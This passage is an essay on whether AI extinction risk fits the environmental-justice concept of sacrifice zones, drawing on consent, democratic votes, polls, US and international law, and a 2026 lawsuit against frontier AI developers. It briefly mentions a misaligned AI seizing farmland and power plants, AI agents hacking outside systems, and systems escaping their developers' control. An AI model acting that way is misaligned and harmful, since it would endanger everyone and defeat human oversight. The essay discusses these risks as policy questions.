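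Klein thinks fossil fuel companies broke this bargain by drilling near people who had believed they were safe. By 2013 more than 15 million Americans lived within a mile of a well drilled and fracked since 2000. The number of rail cars carrying oil in the United States rose from 9,500 in 2008 to about 400,000 in 2013. In July 2013 an oil train exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. Even Rex Tillerson, then the head of Exxon, joined a lawsuit over fracking-related activity near his $5 million home in Texas. Climate change puts everyone else at risk too, since nobody can avoid extreme weather altogether. Klein concludes that "we are all in the sacrifice zone now".

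Klein's sacrifice zone is expanding, but the people in it are not in equal danger. People in the Global South and communities of color elsewhere are still much more likely to live beside a mine or refinery. Klein quotes a civil rights advocate, Deeohn Ferris, who said that everyone is in the same sinking boat but people of color are "closest to the hole".

Klein uses this claim to explain an alliance between people with very different histories. A pipeline from the Alberta tar sands crosses Indigenous land, farms, fishing rivers and upper-middle-class property, so people in all these places have a reason to oppose the same company. Ranchers and Indigenous tribes along the route of the proposed Keystone XL pipeline formed what they called a Cowboy and Indian alliance. The Nez Perce tribe and a conservation group went to court together and kept oversized tar sands machinery off a scenic highway.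 Klein argues that people who used to benefit from sacrifice zones have lost their protection and now share an interest with people who were never protected.

This could work politically for AI too, but Klein's argument doesn't show that extinction risk fits the concept. She describes a protected zone that shrank, but there was never a zone protected from extinction risk. In her account, companies also profit from harm that other people already suffer, whereas extinction would be a future harm. Finally, residents near a fracking well can see it, while someone who hears that AI may kill everyone has to rely on experts.

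The UN experts went nearly as far as Klein. In a May statement, the United Nations' *Environment* (2022), Boyd and three colleagues warned that the planet "is at risk of becoming a human sacrifice zone" if pollution, warming and the loss of species continue. They do not say who would benefit, and the phrase seems to mean a place too damaged to live in. In that sense, human extinction easily qualifies, but the term implies no injustice and could be replaced by "deadly". Using it to allege injustice requires identifying who benefits.

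### Looking for someone who gains

The owners of frontier developers are the obvious candidates for beneficiaries. In Louisiana, a company profits from selling plastic at the same time as its neighbors get cancer. But extinction would kill the owners along with everybody else, so they could enjoy their wealth only as long as it had not happened.

One response is that people lose safety, whether or not they ever lose their lives. While companies develop dangerous systems, everyone becomes less safe and the owners' shares go up. An executive who sold her shares in 2027 and died with everyone else in 2040 would have had thirteen years of wealth gained by putting other people at risk. On this view, she did benefit, and Wenz and Hansson object to this mismatch between those who gain and those who bear the risk. There is still no protected zone, because the executive has given up her own safety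 too. The complaint against her is a good one, but it can be made without the term "sacrifice zone".

People alive now might also gain at the expense of future people. Suppose superintelligence would prevent the roughly 170,000 deaths that now happen every day, but launching it now carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, and waiting ten years would cut that risk to 5 percent. Suppose also that 100 billion people would be born over the next thousand years if humanity survived. The risks and the number of births are invented, and the example ignores births during the wait.

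| | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths among the eight billion people alive now | 800 million | About 990 million |
| Expected number of future people who are never born | 10 billion | 5 billion |

Waiting leads to about 620 million deaths in the present generation over the ten years, and then the loss of 5 percent of the remaining 7.4 billion. People alive now therefore do slightly better if developers hurry, but hurrying loses five billion future lives. This looks like a sacrifice zone in time, in which future people are sacrificed to protect the present generation.

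Environmental justice already covers some harm to future people, and Boyd says that sacrifice zones damage the interests of "present and future generations". Juskus mentions Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which the Shoshone and Paiute consider sacred and where the US government has sought to store nuclear waste. If waste were stored there, someone born nearby in the year 3000 might drink contaminated water, and would be a victim in the same sense as someone harmed today.

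Extinction is different because future people would never live at all. No one could point to a future person whom the gamble made worse off, because people born after it succeeds have lost nothing, and if it fails there are no future people to lose anything.

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns accepts this conclusion in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She works within contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People who never exist can't reject anything, so she doesn't think the loss of their lives makes extinction wrong. She thinks it can be wrong because of what it does to people who exist, such as killing them early or making them dread the end.

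Parfit took the opposite view of how bad the loss would be. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end a human history that might otherwise continue for a very long time.

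Parfit may well be right that extinction would be a terrible loss, but on his argument it is mostly not a loss to anyone in particular, whereas an environmental injustice is something that people do to other people. If so, what many longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future) consider the worst thing about extinction lies outside environmental justice.

A survivable catastrophe avoids much of this problem. If AI wrecked the world's institutions in 2060, a child born in 2090 would exist and would suffer the consequences, while some of those who profited from the technology might have died in 2055, before the harm began. This would have every feature of a sacrifice zone, with a boundary in time instead of space. Some philosophers would still object that a different policy would have led different people to meet and have children, so this child would never have been born.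 Few environmentalists accept that as an excuse for burying waste carelessly, and it is no better as an excuse for imposing AI risk.

The last candidates are rich and powerful states. Boyd describes many environmental injustices as transnational. About 80 percent of shipbreaking, for example, takes place on beaches in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, where unprotected workers are exposed to toxic chemicals. Nuclear testing is a closer parallel to AI, because governments exposed islanders and herders to radiation to gain an advantage over their rivals. Most leading frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, which together have a little over a fifth of the world's people. If their governments let companies take chances with superintelligence to stay ahead, everyone else bears a risk for a contest they have no part in.

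This is a serious complaint, and states, unlike future people, are easy to identify. But the US mainland was thousands of kilometers from the nuclear tests at Bikini, while extinction would kill people in Ohio as surely as people in Malawi. Many people in Ohio would also gain little from winning the race. Powerful states may therefore benefit from the race, but their territory would not be protected from extinction. It could be protected in a catastrophe with survivors, if those states kept the vaccines or grain for themselves.

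In one scenario, somebody gains from the extinction itself. A misaligned system that took over farmland and power plants for its own purposes would be using up the Earth much as mining companies used up the coal lands, and it would be better off than if humans had stopped it. It is unclear whether a machine can benefit in a way that matters morally. Even if it can, developers don't intend this outcome, so it would be strange to accuse them of sacrificing humanity for the machine's sake.

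### What a wider meaning would cost

Residents of polluted places use the term "sacrifice zone" for practical purposes. A group near an industrial complex in Quintero-Puchuncaví, Chile, calls itself Women of Sacrifice Zones in Resistance. Chile's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the air pollution there violated residents' rights and ordered the government to act. If everyone lives in a sacrifice zone, the women can't use the label to argue that the government should clean up their air before other people's.

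Juskus has a similar worry about climate change. According to the Institute for Social Concerns' *Transforming sacrifice zones into sacred zones* (2026), he argues that people who look only at the "hole in the sky" may overlook "the holes in the ground", meaning mines, extraction sites and waste pits in places such as Appalachia. Extinction risk is even less tied to particular places than carbon dioxide is.

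Some evidence suggests that the term can be applied broadly without losing its narrower meaning. Ten years after Klein put everyone in the sacrifice zone, Human Rights Watch used the phrase in the title of a report on Cancer Alley, and readers presumably didn't take it to mean the whole world. But Klein's readers could still tell which parts of her zone were harmed most, whereas extinction would harm every place equally. This difference counts against applying the term to all of humanity, but not against using it for Louisiana.

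Thomas, Joseph and Crow‐Miller (2026), in *Respatializing Toxic Harm*, raise a geographical objection to the whole concept of a sacrifice zone. They argue that pollutants "seep, spill, leak, and drift", which they call fugitive pollution, so the harm spreads beyond the places where it is concentrated. Talk of zones therefore wrongly suggests that people outside them are protected. As an alternative, they explore "disablement", which would locate environmental harm in individual but connected bodies instead of sites on a map.

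About half of the modeled deaths from the turbines in Southaven occur more than 150 kilometers away, so a sacrifice zone drawn around the neighborhood would leave those people out. Exposure is still unequal, however. Nitrogen dioxide is worst near the turbines, and seven of the ten census tracts with the highest cancer risk are in Cancer Alley. The term is probably still usable for places where harm is concentrated, as long as it doesn't imply that everywhere else is safe.

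This critique counts against the term "sacrifice zone" itself. If even a refinery's sacrifice zone has no real boundary, the lack of one is not a special reason to exclude extinction risk. But the critique also removes the reason for talking about zones at all, so it hardly helps someone who wants to call the planet one. The term "disablement" would suit some AI disasters better. It could describe people who survived an engineered virus with damaged lungs, wherever they lived, but it would not cover extinction, because no one would survive.

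The remaining objection concerns the word "humanity". In *Indigenous Science (Fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte argued that stories about a coming climate apocalypse can erase Indigenous peoples, who have already been through the destruction of their societies by colonial violence. Some of them, he wrote, already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia. In *Ecological Crisis, Climate Justice and Racial Justice* (2022), Achiume, then the UN Special Rapporteur on racism, likewise rejects the picture of everyone facing the ecological crisis together. She argues that racially, ethnically and nationally marginalized groups live in global "racial sacrifice zones" and suffer the worst of the crisis. Malm and Hornborg raised a related objection to blaming climate change on the human species, but Whyte and Achiume are concerned with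 who has already suffered.

Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 56 million people, or 90 percent of the Indigenous population of the Americas, had died by 1600, mostly from diseases that Europeans brought. Indigenous peoples survived this catastrophe, but other people then took much of their land. Saying that AI could turn all of humanity into a sacrifice zone puts the descendants of those who lost the land in the same position as the descendants of those who took it. The phrase fits poorly here because people have mainly used it to distinguish such groups. Means and the Northern Cheyenne had good reason to object when officials asked them, rather than the whole nation, to make the sacrifice.

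This objection also counts against extending "sacrifice zone" to all of humanity and in favor of the older meaning. It doesn't make extinction less bad or less likely. Whyte can write about his ancestors' dystopia because their descendants survived and kept rebuilding, and human extinction would end that work. People who warn about AI can acknowledge his point by not calling it the first threat to end a world and by naming the companies and governments creating the danger.

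## Who gets a say when everyone is affected

Suppose North Carolina had spread its contaminated soil evenly across its counties. The residents of Afton could no longer have complained about unfair shares, but they and everyone else in the state could still have objected that officials made up their minds before the hearing. The demand for a say doesn't depend on a disproportionate burden, so people can make it about extinction risk even though that risk leaves no comparison group.

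Environmental law often gives people a say in decisions about risks they share with others. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty whose members are mostly European and Central Asian countries, gives people a right to take part in environmental decisions likely to affect them, without having to show that they would suffer more than their neighbors.

An analyst applying the demand has to find out who could be harmed, who decides, what the people at risk knew beforehand, and whether their answer could have changed the decision. It is often hard to say who a refinery could harm, because someone has to decide how far downwind to draw the line. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that if everyone whom a decision might possibly affect should have a say, then nearly everyone should have a say in nearly everything. That conclusion is correct for extinction risk, which threatens everyone,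 even though it sounds absurd for a refinery.

Very few people make the decisions about AI. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, dated the day before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström (2025) compared the company's head, Sam Altman, to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives, in Häggström's view, he might be risking.

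Häggström found one precedent, from before the first nuclear test in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but in a 1946 report three of them still called further work on the question "highly desirable". The project was secret, so the public could not have objected.

By this standard, then, frontier developers do badly. The harder problem is to say what they should have done instead.

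### A veto for each person

A doctor needs a patient's informed consent to operate. Giving everyone the same right to refuse large projects would stop almost all of them. Suppose one person in a million would refuse a project. In a town of 10,000 people, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody refuses. In a country of ten million, the chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 22,000. In a world of eight billion, about 8,000 people would refuse.

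According to Häggström, Hansson noticed in 2006 that giving each person a veto would in effect prohibit projects that affect many people. But Hansson thought it wrong to call anything weaker than a veto "informed consent", because people would have no right to opt out. Häggström adds that vetoes would have stopped the technological progress that made the world rich.

He thinks geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale changes to the climate, is perhaps the closest analogy to superhuman AI, because it too could affect nearly everyone. In a 2016 paper on geoengineering, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong distinguished explicit, implied and hypothetical consent. Requiring explicit consent from everyone would let any one person veto a decision. People give implied consent through their actions, such as buying a ticket for a boxing match. But they can't leave the planet to avoid extinction risk,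 so staying doesn't imply consent. David Hume similarly argued in the eighteenth century that a man carried onto a ship while asleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard when the alternative is to drown.

Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if they were informed and reasonable. Bostrom's calculations of how much risk is worth taking could be used to argue from hypothetical consent, although he doesn't present them as a substitute for asking people. But whoever does the calculation also decides what counts as reasonable.

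Some people who fear superintelligence might welcome a veto because they want to stop the project. But a veto over every risk of extinction, like a risk limit of zero, would stop far more than AI. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe. To be workable, a right to consent therefore needs something like an absolute threshold.

People who want AI could also object to a ban imposed without consulting them. An 80-year-old woman with cancer, for example, may lose her only chance of a cure. Taking that chance would endanger everyone else, which is a reason not to let her veto a ban, but she has a great deal at stake and should presumably have some say.

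### A vote instead of a veto

Häggström thinks AI companies need democratically legitimate approval from the population at large, and that going ahead without it seems like "an injustice against all of us". This phrase describes an injustice in which no group is treated worse than another. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand the subject. Writing in August 2025, he thought neither condition was met.

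His proposal leaves open who would vote. About 155 million people voted in the 2024 US presidential election, roughly 2 percent of the world's population. An American government that won an election on AI could reasonably claim to speak for Americans, but not for Malawians. A worldwide referendum would include everyone, but no institution exists to hold one, and some governments would not let their citizens vote freely.

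Voters would also need to know what they were approving, and experts disagree about whether the chance of extinction is closer to 3 percent or 90 percent. A surgeon who could say only that the risk of death was somewhere in that range would still have to tell the patient so. Voters can likewise give informed consent despite the uncertainty if they are told about it, but companies and campaigners would have strong reasons to present only the estimates that suit them.

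Another problem is how often to hold a vote. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Voters who approved one release would not have approved the combined risk, so they would need to vote on a limit for AI development as a whole.

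A majority can also impose the risk on everyone else. If 60 percent of humanity voted yes, 3.2 billion people would face a danger they had refused. Majority votes can go badly with local hazards too, since most North Carolinians might well have voted to put the landfill in Afton. With extinction risk, people who vote yes also endanger themselves, but they may expect much larger gains than the people they outvote. An electorate of mostly people like Laura, the shareholder, could approve a project far too risky for Esther, the tailor in Malawi.

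Requiring two-thirds or three-quarters of the vote would protect more of the people who refuse, but it would also let a minority block a project that most people want. Democracies usually protect minorities by not letting a majority decide some matters, such as whether the government may kill an innocent citizen. With an absolute threshold for extinction risk, voters could likewise decide whether to run a risk below the threshold, but not one above it.

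### What people say when asked

Opinion polls are the best available evidence of how people might vote, though they are no substitute for a vote. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. They are more negative about superintelligence. Over half of US voters opposed companies building it, according to a study covered in Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

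The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 64 percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 percent wanted development to go ahead as fast as possible. The institute had an interest in the result and chose the wording, but the answer is consistent with the later polls.

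Opinion elsewhere is more mixed. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned, 16 percent more excited and 42 percent equally concerned and excited. Half of Americans were more concerned, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans. A Gallup poll found much more favorable views. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries.

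These results can all be true, because a person can enjoy using a chatbot and still dread superintelligence. But they show that nobody can infer what people around the world think about extinction risk from what they think about AI in general.

Politico asked about the danger more directly in a poll in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. In each country, between 55 and 65 percent called the risk that AI destroys humanity moderate, substantial or almost inevitable, according to Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*, a summary in Russian that gives no sample sizes. An average of 12 percent chose "almost inevitable". Politico also asked people what should happen next:

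| View | Lowest share in any of the six countries | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| AI has gone far enough and should slow down to reduce the risks | 45.1% | 50.8% |
| Developers should build more powerful models for their benefits | 30.6% | 39.8% |

The implications of these answers depend on which side needs a majority. Companies don't have majority approval to build more powerful models in any of the six countries, but governments hardly have majority approval anywhere to slow them down. Häggström puts the burden of winning approval on the companies, which is how consent normally works, since a patient who says nothing has not agreed to surgery. In practice, the burden is on people who want development to slow down.

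In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. As Scher and colleagues quote it, the prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition is a demand for consent, because companies would have to wait for the public to accept superintelligence even if scientists agreed it was safe. The statement does not define "strong" or specify which public, so it has the same difficulties as Häggström's proposal. Tens of thousands of people signed within weeks, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but the signatories are not a representative sample of humanity.

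### Assemblies chosen by lottery

In a citizens' assembly, organizers choose ordinary people by lottery, let them question experts and give them time to discuss an issue before asking for their views. This helps with some problems of polls, because members learn about the subject first, and with some problems of national elections, because a lottery can cover the whole world.

Organizers tried this for climate change in 2021 with the Global Assembly. They picked 100 places by a lottery weighted by population, then recruited one person near each. The members met online for several weeks and presented a nonbinding declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Among other things, they wanted the right to a healthy environment added to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

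The closest equivalents for AI have dealt with much smaller questions. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Most participants thought chatbots should be allowed to imitate humans and use past conversations as long as users knew about it. More of them thought AI had a positive impact after the discussions than before. The organizers did not ask them to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence.

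When a company chooses the question, pays for the discussion and can ignore the answer, the participants are not the equal partners that the 1991 Principles call for. An assembly would come closer to that standard if governments agreed in advance to follow its decision, but they have given no such body that power over AI. Even with that power, 100 people would be deciding for eight billion, and anyone not picked in the lottery would have had an equal chance of a say but no actual say.

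### Harm to everyone in American courts

People who had no say in a decision sometimes sue over it. To have standing in a US federal court, they must first show that they have suffered, or are about to suffer, a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. Judges reject "generalized grievances", such as a citizen's complaint that the government is breaking the law. This rule might seem to automatically bar lawsuits over extinction risk, because everyone shares that risk.

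In *United States v. SCRAP* (1973), the Supreme Court held that people can sue over a harm even if many others share it. A group of law students objected to a 2.5 percent surcharge on rail freight. They argued that it would discourage recycling, so companies would cut more timber, mine more minerals and leave more litter in the parks around Washington where the students hiked. Anyone who used those parks could have said the same, but the Court let the students sue. It reasoned that if widely shared harms could not be challenged, "the most injurious and widespread Government actions could be questioned by nobody". The students later lost their case, and the Court has since been much less willing to accept such a long chain of causes.

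In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), several states sued because EPA had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court found that Massachusetts had standing to sue because it was losing coastal land to rising seas, and that it didn't matter how many others faced similar losses. The Court also gave Massachusetts "special solicitude" because it was a state rather than a private citizen. It said the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote, is nevertheless real". Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that global warming harms humanity at large and so can hardly be a particular injury to anyone.

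In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), 21 young people asked a federal court to order the government to draw up a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. The appeals court agreed that some of them had been harmed individually. One had left her home because of water scarcity, and another had repeatedly fled floods. The court also accepted that government policy had probably contributed to these injuries. But two of the three judges dismissed the case because they thought only Congress and the president could make and supervise such a plan. The third, Josephine Staton, compared the government's position to shutting down the country's only defenses as an asteroid approached.

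None of these plaintiffs failed because too many other people were in danger. But those who showed an injury pointed to something particular, such as a favorite park, a strip of coast or a flooded house. Extinction risk has not yet injured anyone in this way. The Supreme Court has said that a risk of future harm can justify a suit to prevent it if the harm is sufficiently imminent and substantial, and experts disagree about whether extinction is either. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt anyone can sue before a disaster happens.

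A resident of south Memphis can therefore probably go to court over the turbines' exhaust, because it is already in her air. She would find it much harder to get a judge to consider extinction risk, even though it is the greater danger to her by the forecasters' estimate.

### Duties owed to every state

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on climate change. Law students from Pacific islands had started the campaign for it, and Vanuatu persuaded the UN General Assembly to request it. The judges unanimously found that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. This duty includes regulating private companies.

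They also found that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole. Any state may therefore object when another breaks it, even if the objecting state has suffered no more than others. A state without an injury of its own can demand that the conduct stop, but it can't claim compensation for itself. This is nearly the reverse of the American approach, in which plaintiffs can't sue without an injury of their own.

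Climate change endangers some countries far more than others, and small island states asked the ICJ to take that into account. The court recognized their vulnerability and accepted that rich and poor countries may have to take different levels of care. But it said that especially vulnerable states are in principle entitled to the same remedies as other injured states. The court thus treated climate change as a danger that is both shared and unequal.

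Advisory opinions are not binding, and this one depends partly on climate treaties that have no equivalent for AI. Anyone arguing that states owe one another similar care over superintelligence would have to rely on the general duty to prevent serious harm across borders. Most of the court's reasoning about that duty concerns damage to the environment. An AI system that took over farmland or blocked sunlight would cause such damage, but it would be odd if the law covered human extinction only when the environment was also harmed.

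### The suit against frontier developers

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco state court to stop the development of more capable AI. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best at the time of filing. They also want to stop AI systems from doing or directing research into more capable ones without human control.

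The plaintiffs in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describe a danger that everyone shares. They say that the AI companies themselves assign "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including "the deaths of literally every human being on the planet". Much of their evidence consists of executives' statements, such as Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They also cite a securities filing from the same week as the complaint, in which Anthropic said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

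The advocacy groups claim a much smaller injury to themselves. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

The plaintiffs chose to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023, the state's supreme court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.* that an organization's own spending can count as such a loss under certain conditions. Justice Evans's opinion, quoted by the law firm GMSR, requires the organization to have spent the money "in furtherance of a bona fide, preexisting mission" that the practice threatened, and the spending must be separate from the cost of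 the lawsuit.

The nonprofits' claim seems designed to meet these conditions, although the court may disagree. A group that had to drop campaigns on other subjects has the clearest case. One that exists to warn about AI might find it harder to show that doing so was a diversion. Suing in a state court probably helped, because a federal judge might have dismissed the suit quickly. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that medical groups could not challenge rules on an abortion drug merely because they had spent money opposing them.

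The complaint lists five practices as unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

1. having AI systems improve themselves recursively;
2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

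The plaintiffs have the most evidence for the fourth, because AI agents have already broken into outside systems, and the least for the second, because no statute plainly prohibits developing superintelligence.

The nonprofits also argue that the companies are causing a public nuisance, the legal term for an interference with a whole community's health, comfort or property. California's nuisance law applies even if the harm is unequal, so it can cover a danger to everyone. But private plaintiffs can ordinarily sue over a public nuisance only if they have suffered a special injury, so the right to sue again depends on bearing a disproportionate burden. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the nonprofits may be able to show lost money instead.

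When Bot Mutiny reported on the case on November 13, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. Even if the nonprofits can sue, they face the objection that defeated the young people in *Juliana*, that judges should not set national policy. Their request is simpler in one respect, because they want companies to stop doing something, whereas the young people wanted a plan for the whole energy system. Still, the judge would have to define "more capable" and check compliance for years, while developers outside the case carried on.

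A state government may have an easier time in court than a nonprofit, as Massachusetts did. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails. His suit is mainly about harm to young people, which is easier to prove than extinction risk. Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report in which OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume without more safeguards. If the filing caused the pause, an official elected only by Floridians gained some influence over a risk to the whole world.

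### People with no vote and no court

Esther can't vote for Florida's attorney general, California's judges or the American president. Most people, like her, live outside the United States and China, and Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out either. Malawi could regulate how people there use AI but has no power over how companies in California train it.

Even proposals to stop superintelligence would give people like Esther little say. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, an Executive Council would make the decisions. Its only initial members would be the United States and China, though other powerful states might join it later. Scher and colleagues argue that no halt can work without these two countries and that a small council can respond quickly. They also expect nearly every other country to join the agreement, if necessary under the threat of sanctions. Esther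 would be safer if the halt worked, but she would have no more influence over it than she has over the companies.

In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All member states, including Malawi, can take part in the dialogue, but it can't bind companies or governments.

Esther may already have a legal claim to protection, however. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI because of the danger of extinction. It starts from the precautionary principle, which holds that when harm may be serious or irreversible, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay. The paper treats this as a general principle of international law and combines it with the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as not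 to kill them. If both steps are right, a government can't wait for experts to agree on the probability of extinction before regulating AI.

This argument would protect people who are outvoted, since a majority can't vote away someone else's right to life. It also doesn't require showing a disproportionate burden, because each person has the right separately. The first step is more doubtful, because lawyers still disagree about whether the precautionary principle is binding in general, although the ICJ's climate opinion treated precaution as part of due diligence. A government might also reply that during a delay people would die of diseases that superintelligence could cure. But Druzin and colleagues describe a duty to reduce the danger, which leaves room for argument about how fast to proceed once a government has done so.

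Esther's right would also have to apply across a border. The main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and in 2018 the UN committee that monitors it said that states must control companies whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the right to life of people abroad. A frontier developer in San Francisco could well have such an effect on a tailor in Malawi. But the United States has long denied that the covenant protects people outside its territory, and China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

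Enforcing the duty would be harder still. The United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the committee, and when it ratified the covenant, it declared that people can't rely on the treaty directly in American courts. Malawi's government could not simply take the matter to the ICJ, because neither the United States nor China accepts that court's general jurisdiction. Malawi could instead ask the General Assembly, where each country has one vote, to request an advisory opinion on AI, as Vanuatu did on climate change.
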